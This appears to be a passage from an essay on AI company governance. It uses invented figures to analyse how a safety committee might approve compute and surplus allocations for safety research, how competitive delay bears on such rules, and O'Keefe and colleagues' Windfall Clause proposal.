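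These outcomes depend on each side acting as described, and a determined chief executive could do better or worse than the table suggests. The table also presents more compute for safety as desirable, but in some quarters it would not be. If the safety teams had 2 units sitting idle while paying customers faced outages, a good committee would approve the whole request, and the 10% minimum would keep unused compute from those customers.

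### Unelected members and rivals without a committee

Fried and Reiter's objection to self-appointed guardians applies here too. Nobody outside the company elected the three directors, yet they could keep chips from a product that millions of people want. The objection is weaker if the directors only have an approval right over safety's chips, because they can then at most preserve a share that management agreed to earlier. They can't raise it, stop a release or dismiss anyone. The public didn't elect the executives either, and executives usually have a larger financial interest in how the chips are divided. The objection is stronger against a committee that holds its own chips and chooses its own successors, because it could spend years on projects that neither the company nor the public values.

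Competition from rivals is the harder problem. A refusal leaves the developer with 39 units for capability research instead of 41, while a competitor with no committee faces no such limit. If the developer's compute triples every year, the rate used earlier as an illustration, it reaches any given level of capability compute about 17 days later than under management's plan. A rule that gave safety a third of research compute would leave only 29.3 units for capability research, and the delay would be a little under four months.

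The calculation leaves out that a weaker model may earn less, which would leave less money for chips and lengthen the delay. It also leaves out that some safety research improves the product, which could shorten the delay. The estimate is still good enough to separate the two cases. Few companies would lose their place in the market over 17 days, but four months is a long time in this industry. A developer that adopted the one-third rule alone might later abandon it, as Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, so a rule that large would probably have to bind every leading developer at once.

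### Dividing a year's surplus

By the end of the year, the same developer has taken in $40 billion. It spent $20 billion on running the business and serving customers and $16 billion on research, which leaves a surplus of $4 billion. Management proposes to spend $3 billion of the surplus on computing capacity for the next model, use $700 million to cut prices and give $300 million to safety. Shareholders would get no cash but would benefit if the next model sold well. The committee thinks safety should get $600 million.

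An advisory role or a comply-or-explain rule would work much as it did for the chips, but an approval right would be more useful this time. If the committee refused the plan, the money would stay in the bank, and the delay would hurt management most because it is in a hurry to sign contracts for capacity. Management would probably offer another $100 million or $200 million for safety to get a quick agreement. Users would also have to wait for their price cuts, which are part of the same plan, so the committee should let those go ahead separately.

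Management can easily avoid a rule that gives safety a fixed share of the surplus, though such a rule looks simpler. Suppose safety is due 15% of a $4 billion surplus, or $600 million. If management rents an extra $3 billion of computing capacity in December and records it as a research cost, the surplus falls to $1 billion and safety gets $150 million, half of what management had first offered. The company can prevent this by applying the percentage before it deducts research costs. Three percent of the $20 billion left after running the business and serving customers is also $600 million, and renting more chips for research does not reduce it. Management could still move costs between categories, for example by recording research staff as a customer service cost, but the analysts would have a better chance of noticing.

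The second rule also works in a year without a surplus, when a 15% share of the surplus would give safety no new money. Safety researchers need steady funding more than occasional large sums, because experiments can run for years and good staff will not join a team that may lose its budget in twelve months. The committee could therefore put the $600 million into a reserve and release $200 million a year. The delay harms safety work less than it seems to, because a company that buys capacity well in advance cannot get many extra chips in the same year, even if it spends the money immediately.

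In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away a substantial part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. The division of profits that large would matter to far more people than the company's customers and shareholders. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so a company would need over $1 trillion in annual profit before it owed anything, far more than the invented developer's $4 billion.

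Companies might be willing to sign because the threshold is so high. A promise about profits that will probably never arrive costs little today, and it could earn goodwill from staff, governments and the public. But a company that did earn $1 trillion would have strong reasons to challenge the contract, move profits to a related firm or spend the money before it counted as profit, and it might be powerful enough to succeed. OpenAI made a similar promise when it capped investors' returns, and it dropped the cap before any investor is known to have reached it. A government could instead tax such profits without the company's consent, but the revenue would stay in that country unless the government chose to share it.

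A badly written clause could even encourage companies to rush. If the chief executive decided where the money went, winning the race would give him a fortune and a say in how part of it was spent. An independent body should therefore control the payments. It would need different members from an allocation committee, because choosing between hospitals and schools in poor countries takes different skills from reading chip logs. The clause takes effect only after the company has paid for its research, so it would not have settled whether the safety teams kept their 2 units.
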